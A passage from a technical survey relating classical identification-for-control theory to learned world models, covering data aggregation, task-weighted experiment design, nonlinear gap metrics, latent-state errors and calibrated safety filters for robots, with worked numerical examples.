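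Here J is the expected total cost, with a cost k steps ahead weighted by γᵏ. The policy π̂ is the learned one, and π′ is any policy to compare it with. The term ε_oc is the loss from solving the control problem inexactly, and ε is the model's average error on the exploration data. Λ is the range of the costs times γ/(1 − γ)². The factor c is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often a policy visits a pair to how often the pair appears in the exploration data.

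The factor c_π̂ can be large. Suppose 1 per cent of the exploration data come from a region where the new policy spends half its time. A model with an error of 0.1 in that region and none elsewhere has an average error of 0.001 on the exploration data, but 0.05 under the new policy. Nobody can bound c_π̂ in advance, because the new policy depends on the model.

Ross and Bagnell's remedy is to aggregate data over many rounds.

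1. Compute a policy from the current model.
2. Collect new transitions, half from a fixed exploration distribution and half by running the current policy.
3. Add them to all earlier data, fit the model to the whole set, and return to the first step.
4. At the end, choose the policy in the sequence that had the lowest cost on the real system.

For the chosen policy, the bound becomes

J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + ε_oc + c_π′ · Λ · (ε_model + ε_regret),

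where ε_oc is now an average over the rounds. The smallest average error that any model in the class can achieve on the collected data is ε_model, and ε_regret vanishes as the rounds accumulate. The factor c_π̂ has disappeared. Half of each round's data come from the current policy, so an average error of 0.001 on those data means an error of at most 0.002 under that policy.

The remaining factor, c_π′, is small if the exploration data resemble those a good policy would produce. Gevers recommended much the same kind of data for simple models. The closed-loop theorem of Hjalmarsson and colleagues also supports using such data, but unlike this bound it assumes that the model class contains the plant.

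The bound is loose. With costs between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, Λ is 9,900, but the total cost cannot exceed 100, so the product of c_π′ and the model error must be below about 0.01 for the bound to exclude anything. Aggregation also does not remove bias. For the plant y = u + 1 and the model y = θu, plain alternation settled at u = 1.28 with a cost of 2.16. If half the data always come from the optimal input, u = 1, the alternation settles at u = 1.24 with a cost of 2.12, still above the optimum of 2. ε_model stays above zero because no model in the class is right at both inputs.

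Ross and Bagnell tested the method on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls. The helicopter first had to hover in strong noise. In a harder version, the controls also acted one step late, which the linear model could not represent. They tried three sources of exploration data: small random deviations from the desired trajectory, an expert controller, and the same expert with noise added to its commands. With aggregation, all three led to good hovering. When they fitted the model only once, to exploration data alone, only one source worked in each version of the task. Aggregation also did better in a manoeuvre where the helicopter circles four times with its nose pointing at the centre.

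In the hovering task the learned policy eventually outperformed the expert, although the expert's design used the simulator's true equations, linearised at the hover point. The noise kept pushing the helicopter away from that point, and a linear model fitted to the states it visited was more useful. Similarly, the best linear model of the sugar mill depended on the conditions that the controller maintained.

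An earlier algorithm by Abbeel and Ng used expert data in the first round only. It improved at first and then stalled. Ross and Bagnell attribute this to the shrinking share of exploration data, which can eventually have little effect on a model fitted to the whole dataset.

### Experiments weighted by the task

In experiment design the classical criterion has survived almost unchanged. Lee, Ziemann and colleagues (2024), in *Active Learning for Control-Oriented Identification of Nonlinear Systems*, study systems of the form x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t); φ) + w(t), where φ contains the unknown parameters and w is Gaussian noise. The learner may run N episodes before it has to propose a controller, and should choose the exploration policy that minimises

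tr[H · F⁻¹].

H is the cost curvature and F is the Fisher information, both from the optimal LQR rate, but F is now taken over one episode. The expression is therefore the classical tr[W P] in another notation, up to constant factors.

Both matrices depend on the unknown φ, so the algorithm has two stages, like that of Barenthin and colleagues. It spends some of the episodes on an initial policy, fits a rough model, and uses that model to search for the best exploration policy. It then runs this policy in most of the remaining episodes, fits the model again to the new data, and designs the controller as if the result were exact. With probability 1 − δ, the excess cost is at most about

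(2 + 4 ln(4/δ)) · tr[(H + νI) · F⁻¹] / N

for the best exploration policy available, once N is large enough. At 95 per cent confidence the factor in front is about 20. The small number ν gives every parameter some weight. Without it, a parameter that does not affect the cost could remain unidentified, as happened when a constant input left one direction of the confidence set unbounded.

The theorem extends a classical theory that was asymptotic and mostly linear, but its conditions are demanding. The model class must contain the system, and the learner must measure the full state. The dynamics and the controllers must be smooth, the initial policy must identify the parameters at least slowly, and some exploration policy must provide information about all of them. Lee, Ziemann and colleagues did not try to find a tight threshold for the number of episodes, so the theorem does not establish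 how many are enough in practice. They also did not address computation. The classical design problem for linear plants is convex, but for a nonlinear system the search for an exploration policy may stop at a local minimum.

The main example is a point moving in a plane with four hidden centres that repel it. The force is 3.9 at a distance of 0.5 from a centre and less than 0.001 at a distance of 3, so a centre can be located only from data collected near it. The controller has to hold the point at a distance of 0.5 from one of the centres. Random inputs rarely brought the point near that centre. A-optimal design, which minimises the unweighted sum of the parameter variances, sent the point to all four. The task-weighted design concentrated on the relevant centre and had the lowest excess cost throughout, averaged over 100 runs. If the four centres were equally hard to locate, splitting the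 data evenly would give the relevant one a quarter of the data and about four times the variance it would have if all the data were collected near it. The advantage of the task-weighted design depends on having many parameters that the task does not need.

In *Control-Oriented Identification for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Anderson and Hespanha (2024) drop the quadratic approximation behind tr[W P]. They start from a prior distribution over plants and choose the input sequence that minimises the expected control cost after the experiment. In each step of the search, they draw 1,000 plants from the prior, simulate the experiment on each, estimate the plant, design the controller and calculate its cost on the plant drawn. They then differentiate the cost with respect to the input, through all of these calculations, and adjust the input accordingly. The cost covers only 30 time steps, so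 a destabilising controller has a large but finite cost.

The test problem was a string of three cars that should keep their distance from each other. The experiment lasted only 20 steps, which gave about 100 measured values for estimating 40 unknown parameters. The resulting controllers generally performed better than those from A-optimal and L-optimal designs. L-optimal design weights squared parameter errors, as tr[W P] does. With so little data, the estimates may be far from the true values, where a quadratic approximation is least reliable. However, the problem is no longer convex, and the design is only as good as the prior.

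*The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) shows that a cleverer algorithm cannot avoid the need for task-relevant data, at least for linear plants with noisy and incomplete measurements. It proves a lower bound on the excess cost of any method that turns recorded data into a fixed linear controller, again in terms of H and the inverse of F. The bound applies to the worst plant in a small neighbourhood of the one of interest, because a method that ignores the data could happen to return the right controller for a single plant. Giving the learner a longer history of measurements does not help. The paper also applies the bound to plants known to be hard to control robustly, such as some that first respond in the wrong direction, and shows when they also require a lot of data. It concludes that experiments must excite the parameter directions that matter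 most for the task. If they cannot, the engineer may have to change the plant, for example by moving a sensor.

### Fitting weighted by the task

The classical warning about prediction accuracy mainly concerned simple linear models. In 2020, Lambert and colleagues extended it to learned models of any form and named the problem "objective mismatch", but they had no equivalent of Gevers's identity to show which errors do harm.

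Formentin and Chiuso took the more classical route in 2021 with control-oriented regularisation, which adds prior information relevant to control to the identification loss. Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Smart Predict-Then-Control*, point out that this method is limited to linear systems, and propose to evaluate a model by the control inputs it leads to. They start from an ordinary prediction fit and keep its residuals as examples of disturbances. For each candidate θ they compute the best input plan U(θ) and then lower the objective

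2·F(U(θ), θ) − F(U(θ), θ_aux)

by gradient descent. F(U, θ) is the cost that model θ predicts for plan U, and θ_aux is a second, auxiliary model.

This objective can fall while the real cost rises. Suppose the plant is x(1) = 1 + b·u with b = 1, the cost is x(1)² + u², and the auxiliary model is exact. When the learned model has b = 1, 2 and 3, the objective is 0.50, −0.12 and −0.38, but the real cost of the resulting plan is 0.50, 0.52 and 0.58. Gradient descent would therefore move away from the correct model towards one in which the plan has a lower cost. Li and colleagues call the objective heuristic. They prove that lowering it improves real performance if the decrease is large enough compared with the change in θ, but the constant in this condition cannot be computed from data.

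They tested the method on a simulated quadrotor following a 24-second path in wind, with three random seeds.

| Method | Tracking error (m) | Closed-loop cost | Squared prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction fit | 0.199 | 28.7 | 0.0015 |
| Prediction fit with a control-cost penalty | 0.376 | 35.4 | 0.0021 |
| Training through the controller | 0.084 | 19.2 | 0.0028 |
| New objective, auxiliary model fixed | 0.073 | 18.1 | 0.0024 |
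| New objective, auxiliary model updated | 0.060 | 16.5 | 0.0026 |

The model that predicted best gave more than three times the tracking error of the best controller. However, both versions of the new method also received a preview of the estimated wind, while the controller based on the prediction fit did not. Training through the controller also changed the controller's parameters as well as the model. The table therefore does not show how much of the improvement came from a better model. The poor result in the second row is a reason for caution about simply adding a control cost to the prediction loss, but it does not test Formentin and Chiuso's method.

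Evaluating a controller on several models at once can protect against optimistic models. In *Control-oriented meta-learning*, Richards, Azizan and colleagues (2022) fit an ensemble of models to past flight data, then train an adaptive controller in simulation on all of them. The training minimises the average tracking error plus a small penalty on control effort. On simulated planar rotorcraft in wind, this controller tracked better than controllers whose internal models had been trained to fit the data. The ensemble still comes from ordinary regression, so errors that all its models share go undetected.

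In *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control*, Xu, Zhi and colleagues (2026) train a neural model and a policy together for heating a simulated four-storey residential building. The policy sets four thermostats every 15 minutes to keep eight zones between 19 and 24 °C and the electricity bill low. The loss adds up the one-step prediction error, the prediction error over the whole horizon, the predicted violations of the temperature limits and the predicted bill. Zang and colleagues had described a similar criterion that combined designed performance with model error, but their error depended on the new controller, while Xu, Zhi and colleagues compute it from the recorded inputs.

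Xu and colleagues take several precautions to keep the control terms from making the model less accurate. They first train the model on prediction alone until it stops improving. After that, if the gradient of the control terms opposes the prediction gradient, they remove the opposing part. For example, if the prediction gradient is (1, 0), a control gradient of (−2, 3) becomes (0, 3). They also count negative predicted energy use as zero, because the model could otherwise lower the predicted bill by forecasting that the building produces energy.

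The results are mixed. In a week-long test without safety margins, joint training led to 277 degree-hours outside the temperature limits, compared with 55 when the model was trained first and then frozen. The bill was also slightly higher with joint training (€199.65 against €196.83). Xu and colleagues had chosen the settings to provoke violations, so this is not a fair comparison of the two methods, but it shows no benefit from joint training. When they tightened the limits by the size of the model's typical errors, neither policy left the permitted range, and the bills were €248.66 with joint training and €246.80 with the frozen model.

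Joint training reduced the margin needed one step ahead by an average of 31 per cent over 80 settings, but by the fourth step only 7 of the 80 still had a smaller margin than the frozen model. The permitted range is 5 °C wide, so a margin above 2.5 °C on each side leaves no permitted temperature. With a horizon of eight steps, this happened in 76 of the 80 settings, but never with the frozen model. At six steps, raising the weight on the multi-step error from 0.25 to 4 increased the number of workable settings from 0 to 14 out of 16.

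The one-step term in the joint loss, rather than the control terms, could explain at least part of the smaller first-step margin. Xu and colleagues trained the frozen model on multi-step errors alone, and a multi-step fit loses some accuracy at the first step.

### Inheritance and rediscovery

The papers' references show which of these ideas came with knowledge of the classical work.

| Learning result | Classical idea it matches | Classical work it cites |
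|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | Experiment under a controller close to the new one | Ljung's textbook |
| Lee, Ziemann and colleagues | Weight the experiment by the task | Gevers (1993); Hjalmarsson, Gevers and De Bruyne (1996) |
| Richards and colleagues | Judge a model by its behaviour in closed loop | Skelton (1989); Hjalmarsson, Gevers and De Bruyne (1996); Gevers (2005) |
| Li and colleagues | Fit the model to the control task | Gevers (2005); Hjalmarsson (2005) |
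| Xu and colleagues | Fit the model to the control task, over many steps | None on identification for control |

The influence is clearest in experiment design. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues write that their bounds "justify identification-for-control", and *Sequential learning and control* (2023), a paper on targeted exploration, cites both Hjalmarsson's 2005 survey and the work on least costly experiments. Ross and Bagnell seem to have found their result independently. They credit the identification literature with open-loop experiments and persistent excitation, but object that its methods assume the model class contains the system. That is a fair criticism of the textbook method, but Schrama, Zang and others had worked on model classes too simple to contain the system almost twenty years earlier. Xu and colleagues trace the problem to Lambert and colleagues instead. A citation does not prove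 that a method came from the cited work. For example, the algorithm of Lee, Ziemann and colleagues directly extends one that Wagenmaker and others published in 2023.

### A second meaning of "control-oriented"

In *Control-Oriented System Identification*, Sivaranjani, Shi and colleagues (2025) survey methods that are control-oriented in a different sense, because their models must preserve properties of the real system that controller design can use. They describe identification for control as a closely related, long-established line of research based mostly on classical tools, and aim to connect it with machine learning that builds in physical knowledge.

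Dissipativity is one such property. A system is dissipative if its stored energy, in a generalised sense, never grows by more than the energy supplied from outside. If the supply rate is u·y, the system is passive. Under the feedback u = −Ky, a passive system's stored energy changes at a rate of at most −Ky², so it cannot grow for any positive gain K. The plant 1/(s + 1) is passive, with y²/2 as its stored energy. Monotonicity is another useful property. It means that a larger input never leads to a smaller state, just as more heating never makes a room colder. A third is symmetry, which means, for example, that a robot moves the same way whichever direction it faces.

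The survey distinguishes three ways to give a model a property such as passivity: choosing a model structure that always has it, adding a penalty to the fit, or imposing it as a hard constraint. A stable linear model with one input and one output is strictly passive only if the real part of its frequency response G(jω) is positive at every frequency. Sivaranjani and colleagues expect models with such properties to need less data and to be easier to explain, and they point to design methods that give guarantees for systems that have them.

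The two meanings of "control-oriented" lead to different models. Identification for control accepts almost any error that feedback will suppress, including a static gain that is wrong by a factor of five. A property such as passivity has to hold for the whole model, whatever the task, and for the plant as well. The model 100/(s + 1) is passive, so an engineer relying on it would conclude that every positive gain is safe. The version with two extra lags has almost the same step response, but it is not passive and is unstable under unit feedback. The engineer therefore needs a physical reason, not just a good fit, to assume passivity. Given such a reason, the engineer can combine the two approaches by restricting the fit to passive models and choosing the one with the smallest control-weighted error.

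## Where the linear theory stops: nonlinear, high-dimensional models and safety constraints

Control theorists proved most of the classical results for linear plants with a few inputs and outputs, and for the goals of stability and low average cost. A world model for a robot is usually a neural network that receives camera images, and the robot also has limits it must never exceed. The table lists the assumptions behind the main classical results and what could replace each one.

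| Classical result | Assumption it needs | Nearest nonlinear replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Bias integral and prefilters | Superposition, so that each frequency has its own error | Weighting errors by the states the controller visits |
| Spectra of inputs and disturbances | Signals whose statistics stay constant | Averages over repeated episodes |
| Nu-gap certificate | A winding-number count of unstable poles | Lyapunov exponents along a trajectory, or a nonlinear gap |
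| Covariance-based experiment design | Small errors in a model of known order | The same formula near the true parameters, if data can identify them |
| Advantage of closed-loop experiments | A smooth map from model to controller | None in general once a constraint is active |

### What each assumption carries

The static plant y = u³ violates superposition, which requires the response to a sum of inputs to equal the sum of the separate responses. It turns a sine wave of amplitude 1 into one of amplitude 0.75 at the same frequency, plus one of amplitude 0.25 at three times the frequency. If the input amplitude is 2, the component at the original frequency has amplitude 6, so the apparent gain rises from 0.75 to 3. No prefilter can make a single linear model accurate at both amplitudes. The advice behind prefiltering, to make the model accurate where the controller needs it, still applies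 to nonlinear models. Ross and Bagnell follow it by collecting data in the states that the current policy visits.

Spectra describe signals whose statistics stay the same over time, but a robot arm lifting an object onto a shelf goes through each phase of the task only once. If the robot can repeat the task, averages over episodes can replace averages over time. In their 2024 work on active learning, Lee and colleagues compute the information matrix this way, adding up how strongly the next state depends on each parameter at every step of an episode.

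That work also extends covariance-based experiment design to nonlinear systems, but it requires that a small prediction error imply a small parameter error. Neural networks do not satisfy this condition. Swapping two hidden units, with all their weights, changes the parameters a lot without changing any prediction. This may do little harm, since both sets of parameters lead to the same controller. The method worked on its main test example, which has the same symmetry because swapping two of the four repelling centres leaves the dynamics unchanged. Redundant parameters are a more serious problem. If the true output weight of a hidden unit is zero, no experiment gives any information about its input weights. The information matrix F then has no inverse, so the design criterion tr[H·F⁻¹] is undefined.

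The result, like the closed-loop theorem of Hjalmarsson and colleagues, also requires the final controller to change smoothly with the model. This excludes MPC with constraints, where model error can have a different effect. Suppose y = b·u and the engineer wants y to be as large as possible without exceeding 1. The controller sets u = 1/b̂, where b̂ is the estimate of b, so the real output is b/b̂. If the estimate is one per cent too low, the output exceeds the limit by about one per cent. The violation is roughly proportional to the model error, whereas the loss in the linear-quadratic problem grew only with its square. If the estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, half of all experiments lead to a violation, however long the record.

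### Linear models along a trajectory

An engineer can keep many of the linear tools by linearising the plant along the path it follows. If the plant obeys dx/dt = −x³ + u and follows a path x₀(t), a small deviation x̃ obeys

dx̃/dt = −3x₀(t)² · x̃ + ũ,

where ũ is the change in the input. Deviations die out at a rate of 3 per second when x₀ is 1, but only 0.03 per second when x₀ is 0.1. The linearised system changes over time, so it has no fixed poles or transfer function.

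Griggs, Lanzon and Anderson, in *On Vinnicombe Metrics and the Stability Robustness of Linear Time-varying Systems*, use a version of the nu-gap for linear time-varying systems. It relies on Lyapunov exponents, which generalise poles and measure the long-run growth rates of small deviations. The engineer compares how many exponents are positive in two auxiliary systems instead of counting how often a curve winds around zero.

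Even in simple cases, the distance between plants is hard to compute exactly. Griggs and colleagues take the plant 1/(s + 1) and let its output gain vary as 1 + ε·sin(t). The exact distance from the original plant depends on a Riccati differential equation for which they know no closed-form solution. A general bound shows that the distance is at most 0.71ε. A longer calculation, valid for small ε, gives about 0.54ε. For a gain that varies by 10 per cent, these values are 0.071 and 0.054, both far below the plant's margin of 0.707 under unit feedback.

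A robot's path is usually unknown in advance, so the engineer has to consider a class of time-varying systems. The linearisation also holds only for small deviations from each path.

### Distances between nonlinear systems

Georgiou and Smith (1996), in *Robustness analysis of nonlinear feedback systems*, outlined a theory that does not need linearity, and published it in full in 1997. They describe a system by its graph, the set of all its bounded input–output pairs. To compare a model P with a plant P₁, consider a causal rule Φ that maps each pair x in the graph of P to a pair in the graph of P₁. The largest relative change it makes is

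sup ‖Φ(x) − x‖ / ‖x‖ over all pairs x,

where sup is the least upper bound. The gap is the lowest value that such rules can approach. For the systems y = u and y = u + 0.1·sin(u), a rule that leaves the input alone changes the output by at most 0.1|u|. The pair (u, u) has size √2·|u|, so the gap is at most 0.071.

The main theorem resembles Vinnicombe's. A controller that stabilises the model also stabilises the plant if the gap between model and plant is smaller than the margin, which is again the inverse of the largest amplification in the loop. A regional version covers signals up to a given size, so the margin may depend on the size of the disturbances.

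The theorem assumes that zero input produces zero output in both the plant and the controller. A neural network with bias terms generally violates this assumption unless its designer enforces it. French and Bian's *A biased approach to nonlinear robust stability and performance* mentions quantisation errors, sensor offsets and starting states away from equilibrium as other cases the theory does not cover.

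They also show that the margin can be zero for a controller that works. The plant is dy/dt = θy + u with an unknown positive θ, and the controller applies u = −ky while raising k at the rate αy². Any disturbance, however small, makes y grow until k reaches θ. By then the size of y, measured as the square root of the integral of y², is at least √(θ/α). If θ and α are both 1, a disturbance of size 0.001 causes a response of size at least 1. The amplification grows without limit as the disturbance shrinks, so the theorem guarantees nothing. But the loop stays bounded and tolerates small changes in the plant. French and Bian handle such cases by adding a constant to the bound, so that the response may be at most β plus γ times the size of the disturbance.

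Other researchers have proposed variants. Georgiou's *Differential stability and robust control of nonlinear systems* defines a distance for systems that have a linearisation about every operating trajectory. James, Smith and Vinnicombe's *GAP metrics, representations, and nonlinear robust stability* (2005) compares alternative definitions of the nonlinear gap and nu-gap and the stability margins that go with them. *Scaled Relative Graph Separation for Unbounded Nonlinear Systems* (2026) uses a directed gap to describe families in which one nonlinear system changes continuously into another.

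This number is hard to compute for a neural network. A search over test signals may miss the worst one, so it does not give a safe upper bound. Finding the best rule Φ requires a second search, over maps between infinite sets of signals. Any single rule is enough for an upper bound, as in the sine example, but the engineer still has to bound the change it makes for every signal. Vinnicombe obtained upper bounds by enclosing the nonlinear parts in quadratic inequalities and solving a convex problem. Griggs and colleagues describe this as an approach for simple classes of systems. A further problem is that recorded data cover only some of the real plant's signals.

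### Errors in a learned latent state

Many world models predict a latent state, a list of numbers that an encoder computes from images and other measurements. These numbers have no natural units. If the encoder multiplies them all by ten and the rest of the network compensates, every latent error becomes ten times as large, but the predicted images and the robot's behaviour stay the same. The classical distances avoid this problem because they compare inputs and outputs. When the outputs are images, however, a difference of a few pixels may be irrelevant to the robot's task or may show an obstacle it has to avoid.

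A latent state may also omit unstable parts of the system. Suppose one part of a system halves at every step and another grows by 10 per cent. An encoder that keeps only the first part can predict its own next state perfectly, while the second part grows 117-fold in 50 steps. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) cites a proof that an encoder trained to predict the next latent state can minimise its training objective while discarding every unstable part of the system. An identified linear model can also miss an unstable mode if its order is too low, but the engineer can compare its predictions with measured outputs.

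A safety certificate in latent space therefore needs two extra margins before it applies to the real system. One covers the error of the latent dynamics. The other is needed because a safe and an unsafe real state can share one latent state, and a controller that receives only the latent state cannot treat them differently. Mootz and colleagues point out that computing either margin requires the true state, which is not available in practice.

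The observations may not contain the information that a safety constraint depends on. A colour image, for example, may not show whether a pan is hot. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) shows experimentally that latent safety methods can produce unsafe policies when the latent state lacks the variables that define the constraint.

### Why a small average error can break a safety limit

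Suppose a model is exact in 99 per cent of steps and wrong by 1 metre in the rest. Its root-mean-square error is √(0.01 × 1²) = 0.1 metres. If the errors occur independently, the chance of at least one in 100 steps is 63 per cent. A robot that uses this model to stay 0.5 metres from a wall will hit the wall when an error occurs in that direction. A model that is always wrong by 0.1 metres never causes a collision but has the same root-mean-square error, so squared error alone does not show which model meets the safety constraint.

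A planner can make such errors much more frequent, because it compares many candidate actions and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost. Suppose the model underestimates the cost of one action in a hundred by 1, and the true costs of all actions differ by less than 1. An action chosen at random is misjudged 1 per cent of the time. A planner that compares 100 independent candidates has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one misjudged action, and will choose one if it does. With 1,000 candidates, the chance is more than 99.99 per cent. A better optimiser therefore makes the problem worse, unless the planner accounts for the model's uncertainty.

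Stability does not rule out a dangerous peak either. Consider

x₁(t+1) = 0.9x₁(t) + x₂(t) and x₂(t+1) = 0.9x₂(t).

Both states eventually return to zero, so the system is stable. But if it starts at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, x₁ first rises to 3.87 and would exceed a limit of 2. The linear nu-gap theorem has a similar weakness, because it bounds the energy of signals rather than their peaks. A signal of 10 that lasts a hundredth of a second has the same energy as a signal of 1 that lasts a second. The nonlinear gap theory can measure signals by their peaks, but then it also needs a bound on the largest model error.

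This problem arises in *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026), which uses a safety filter with a learned model. The filter corrects the controller's commands so that an energy-like function V falls at a prescribed rate. To allow for model error, V must fall faster by a margin equal to its steepest slope times the largest model error in the region, but training provides only an average squared error. For the model in the example, the margin would have to be based on an error of 1 instead of 0.1.

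### Keeping the error inside a tube

Tube MPC deals with peaks by planning a nominal trajectory under tightened limits and using feedback to keep the real trajectory within a tube around it. If each step adds an error of at most ε, and feedback shrinks the existing error by a factor ρ, the error never exceeds ε/(1 − ρ), which is 0.5 for ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.8. Without feedback, the earlier bound on compounding errors would reach 5.7 after 20 steps if the system multiplied errors by 1.1 at each step. As in linear theory, feedback reduces the effect of model errors, but ε has to be the worst one-step error, so the tube for the model that is occasionally wrong by 1 would have a half-width of 5.

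The factor ρ is hard to establish for a neural network. Xu and colleagues explain that a model that uses a history of measurements copies most of that history unchanged at each step. As a result, ρ cannot be less than 1 in the usual norm, and the error bound grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. Contraction theory, which studies whether neighbouring trajectories converge, can sometimes provide a better bound. But according to *Learning Tube-Certified Control using Robust Contraction Metrics* (2023), most methods that learn contraction certificates with neural networks assume precisely known dynamics.

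For their simulated residential building, Xu and colleagues instead used conformal prediction, which sets the margins from recorded errors. For each forecast step, they collected the model's errors on separate data and chose a margin that should cover a new error 99 per cent of the time. This coverage holds if the new case is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning their order carries no information. They then moved the temperature limits inward by these margins.

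The study also tested an MPC controller that optimised its plan online with a learned model. In the same deliberately demanding test, a cold January week, the controller without margins accumulated 15.3 degree-hours outside the permitted range and strayed from it by at most 1.08 °C. Adding margins reduced these figures to 0.09 degree-hours and 0.25 °C, but raised the electricity bill by 2.9 per cent. Small violations remained possible because the controller could relax the limits when it found no feasible plan, and because the margins do not cover every error.

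The margins grew from 1.12 °C at the first forecast step to 2.35 °C at the fourth, an hour ahead, which left only 0.3 °C of the 5 °C range for the plan. The average time per decision rose from 2.4 to 12.1 seconds, which is still short compared with the 15 minutes between decisions.

Xu and colleagues also computed a certificate for the trained policies. They measured how often the first predicted step met the tightened limits in all eight zones, then subtracted an allowance for the limited number of tests and a further 1 per cent for errors larger than the margin. The result is a lower bound on the probability that the building will stay within its limits after the next decision. With joint training of model and policy, the median bound over 80 settings was 0.814, which would allow violations after about 125 of the 672 decisions in a week. With a frozen model, the bound was never above 0.003,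 although one such policy had no violations in the test week. As with the nu-gap, a weak certificate may only mean that the bound is conservative.

### Safety filters that rely on a world model

A safety filter checks each action a robot's task policy proposes and switches to a backup policy if the action looks dangerous. One way to build the filter is reachability analysis, which assigns each state a value equal to the smallest safety margin the robot would ever have from that state under the best possible policy. A negative value means failure is unavoidable. For systems that use camera images, researchers learn this value from trajectories generated by a world model, so errors in the model carry over to the filter.

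Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give an example in which the model goes outside its training data and predicts that the robot will jump from the edge of failure to a safe position. To guard against this, they train several predictors and treat a state as unsafe when the predictors disagree too much.

Using disagreement between predictors to detect model error works only if the disagreement grows with the error. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested this for the recurrent latent model in Dreamer, a widely used family of world-model methods. It compared 50-step forecasts with the true dynamics on four simulated control tasks, with five training runs each, and measured uncertainty by the disagreement among five separate predictors. Disagreement indicated errors in single steps.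 Over longer forecasts, however, the latent state tended to drift back towards regions common in the training data, where the predictors agreed even though the forecast had moved away from the true dynamics. If those regions also had high rewards, the model overestimated the return. In models that predict physical states directly, forecasts instead became unstable and disagreement rose.

The safety filter in *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) therefore measures the model's error at each step by comparing the latent state the model predicted with the one the encoder infers from the new observation. Recent errors determine the radius of a ball around the next prediction, up to a fixed maximum. The filter then searches the ball for the state with the lowest safety value and uses that value to decide whether to intervene. The maximum radius was 2.0 in a simulated task and 4.5 on a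 real robot arm, but these values cannot be compared because the latent spaces differ.

In the first simulation, a car trained on a normal surface entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast. The predictors' disagreement stayed low, and the earlier filters let the car crash. But the observed prediction error rose sharply, and the new filter steered the car away in time.

The real arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed 120 recorded trajectories, half of them failures, with each of four methods. The conditions were normal operation, a sudden forceful throw, and observations that arrived ten steps late. With late observations, the best of the earlier filters rescued half as many failed trajectories as the new one. The filter of Seo and colleagues also did well on forceful throws, which it detected as unfamiliar. In a separate simulation where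 the arm had to avoid knocking over a vase, that filter had the fewest failures under changed conditions but often stalled.

The theorem behind the new filter guarantees much less than these results suggest. With the settings used on the real arm, it guarantees, with a probability of at least 75 per cent, that the error exceeds the radius in no more than about 51 per cent of the steps in a 300-step (20-second) run. It does not limit how large the error can be in those steps. It also assumes that new trajectories resemble the calibration data, but the filter's interventions may make them differ. Cao and Bansal state that their method gives no formal safety guarantee.

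Mootz and colleagues calibrate the filter's decision to accept or refuse an action instead of the prediction error. They collect actions known to lead to danger and set the threshold so that the filter accepts a new dangerous action with probability at most δ. For δ = 0.01, this takes at least 99 examples. The bound holds for any latent state, even a poor one, if the new dangerous actions are exchangeable with the recorded ones. But it applies to one action at a time, so the chance of accepting at least one dangerous action can grow as the planner proposes more of them.

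A poor latent state makes a calibrated filter refuse more safe actions. To measure this, Mootz and colleagues grouped similar latent states and actions into cells and counted the safe examples that shared a cell with a dangerous one. If 200 of 1,000 safe examples do, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least those 200 to reject every recorded danger. In a visual navigation task, they compared three designs: a classifier on top of an unchanged world model, a world model trained partly on safety labels, and a separate encoder trained only on those labels. The separate encoder had the least overlap between safe and dangerous examples, and its filter refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals. This agrees with the classical advice to fit a model to its purpose, although here the planner and the safety check use different models.

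### When local results are enough

Many controllers keep the system near one operating point most of the time, and there the linear theory may be all an engineer needs. The torque that gravity exerts on a pendulum is proportional to the sine of its angle, which a linear model replaces with the angle itself. The resulting error is 0.2 per cent at 0.1 radians and 19 per cent at 1 radian, so the linear model is adequate if the controller keeps the angle below 0.1 radians. Linear models also sufficed for the hovering helicopter and the sugar mill, once the data came from the conditions the controller maintained.

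The nonlinear theorems support this view. Near the true parameters, Lee and colleagues bound the excess cost by the familiar quadratic term plus a remainder that grows with the cube of the parameter error. If both terms have a coefficient of 1, the remainder is a tenth of the quadratic term at an error of 0.1 and equal to it at an error of 1. The regional gap theorem likewise gives a guarantee only for disturbances up to a certain size.

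For average cost, this is a good answer to most of the objections above. It is less convincing for safety constraints, because the engineer must first show that the system stays in the region where the local model is valid, and that requirement is itself a limit on a peak value. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* assumes that the system stays within such a region and checks this only by experiment. Constraints also tend to lie at the edge of the operating region, where data are scarce. Collecting data under a controller close to the new one, as the classical theory recommends, does not help, because a careful controller stays away from the limit. The engineer therefore needs physical knowledge of what happens near the limit, or separate tests there under conditions where a violation does no harm.
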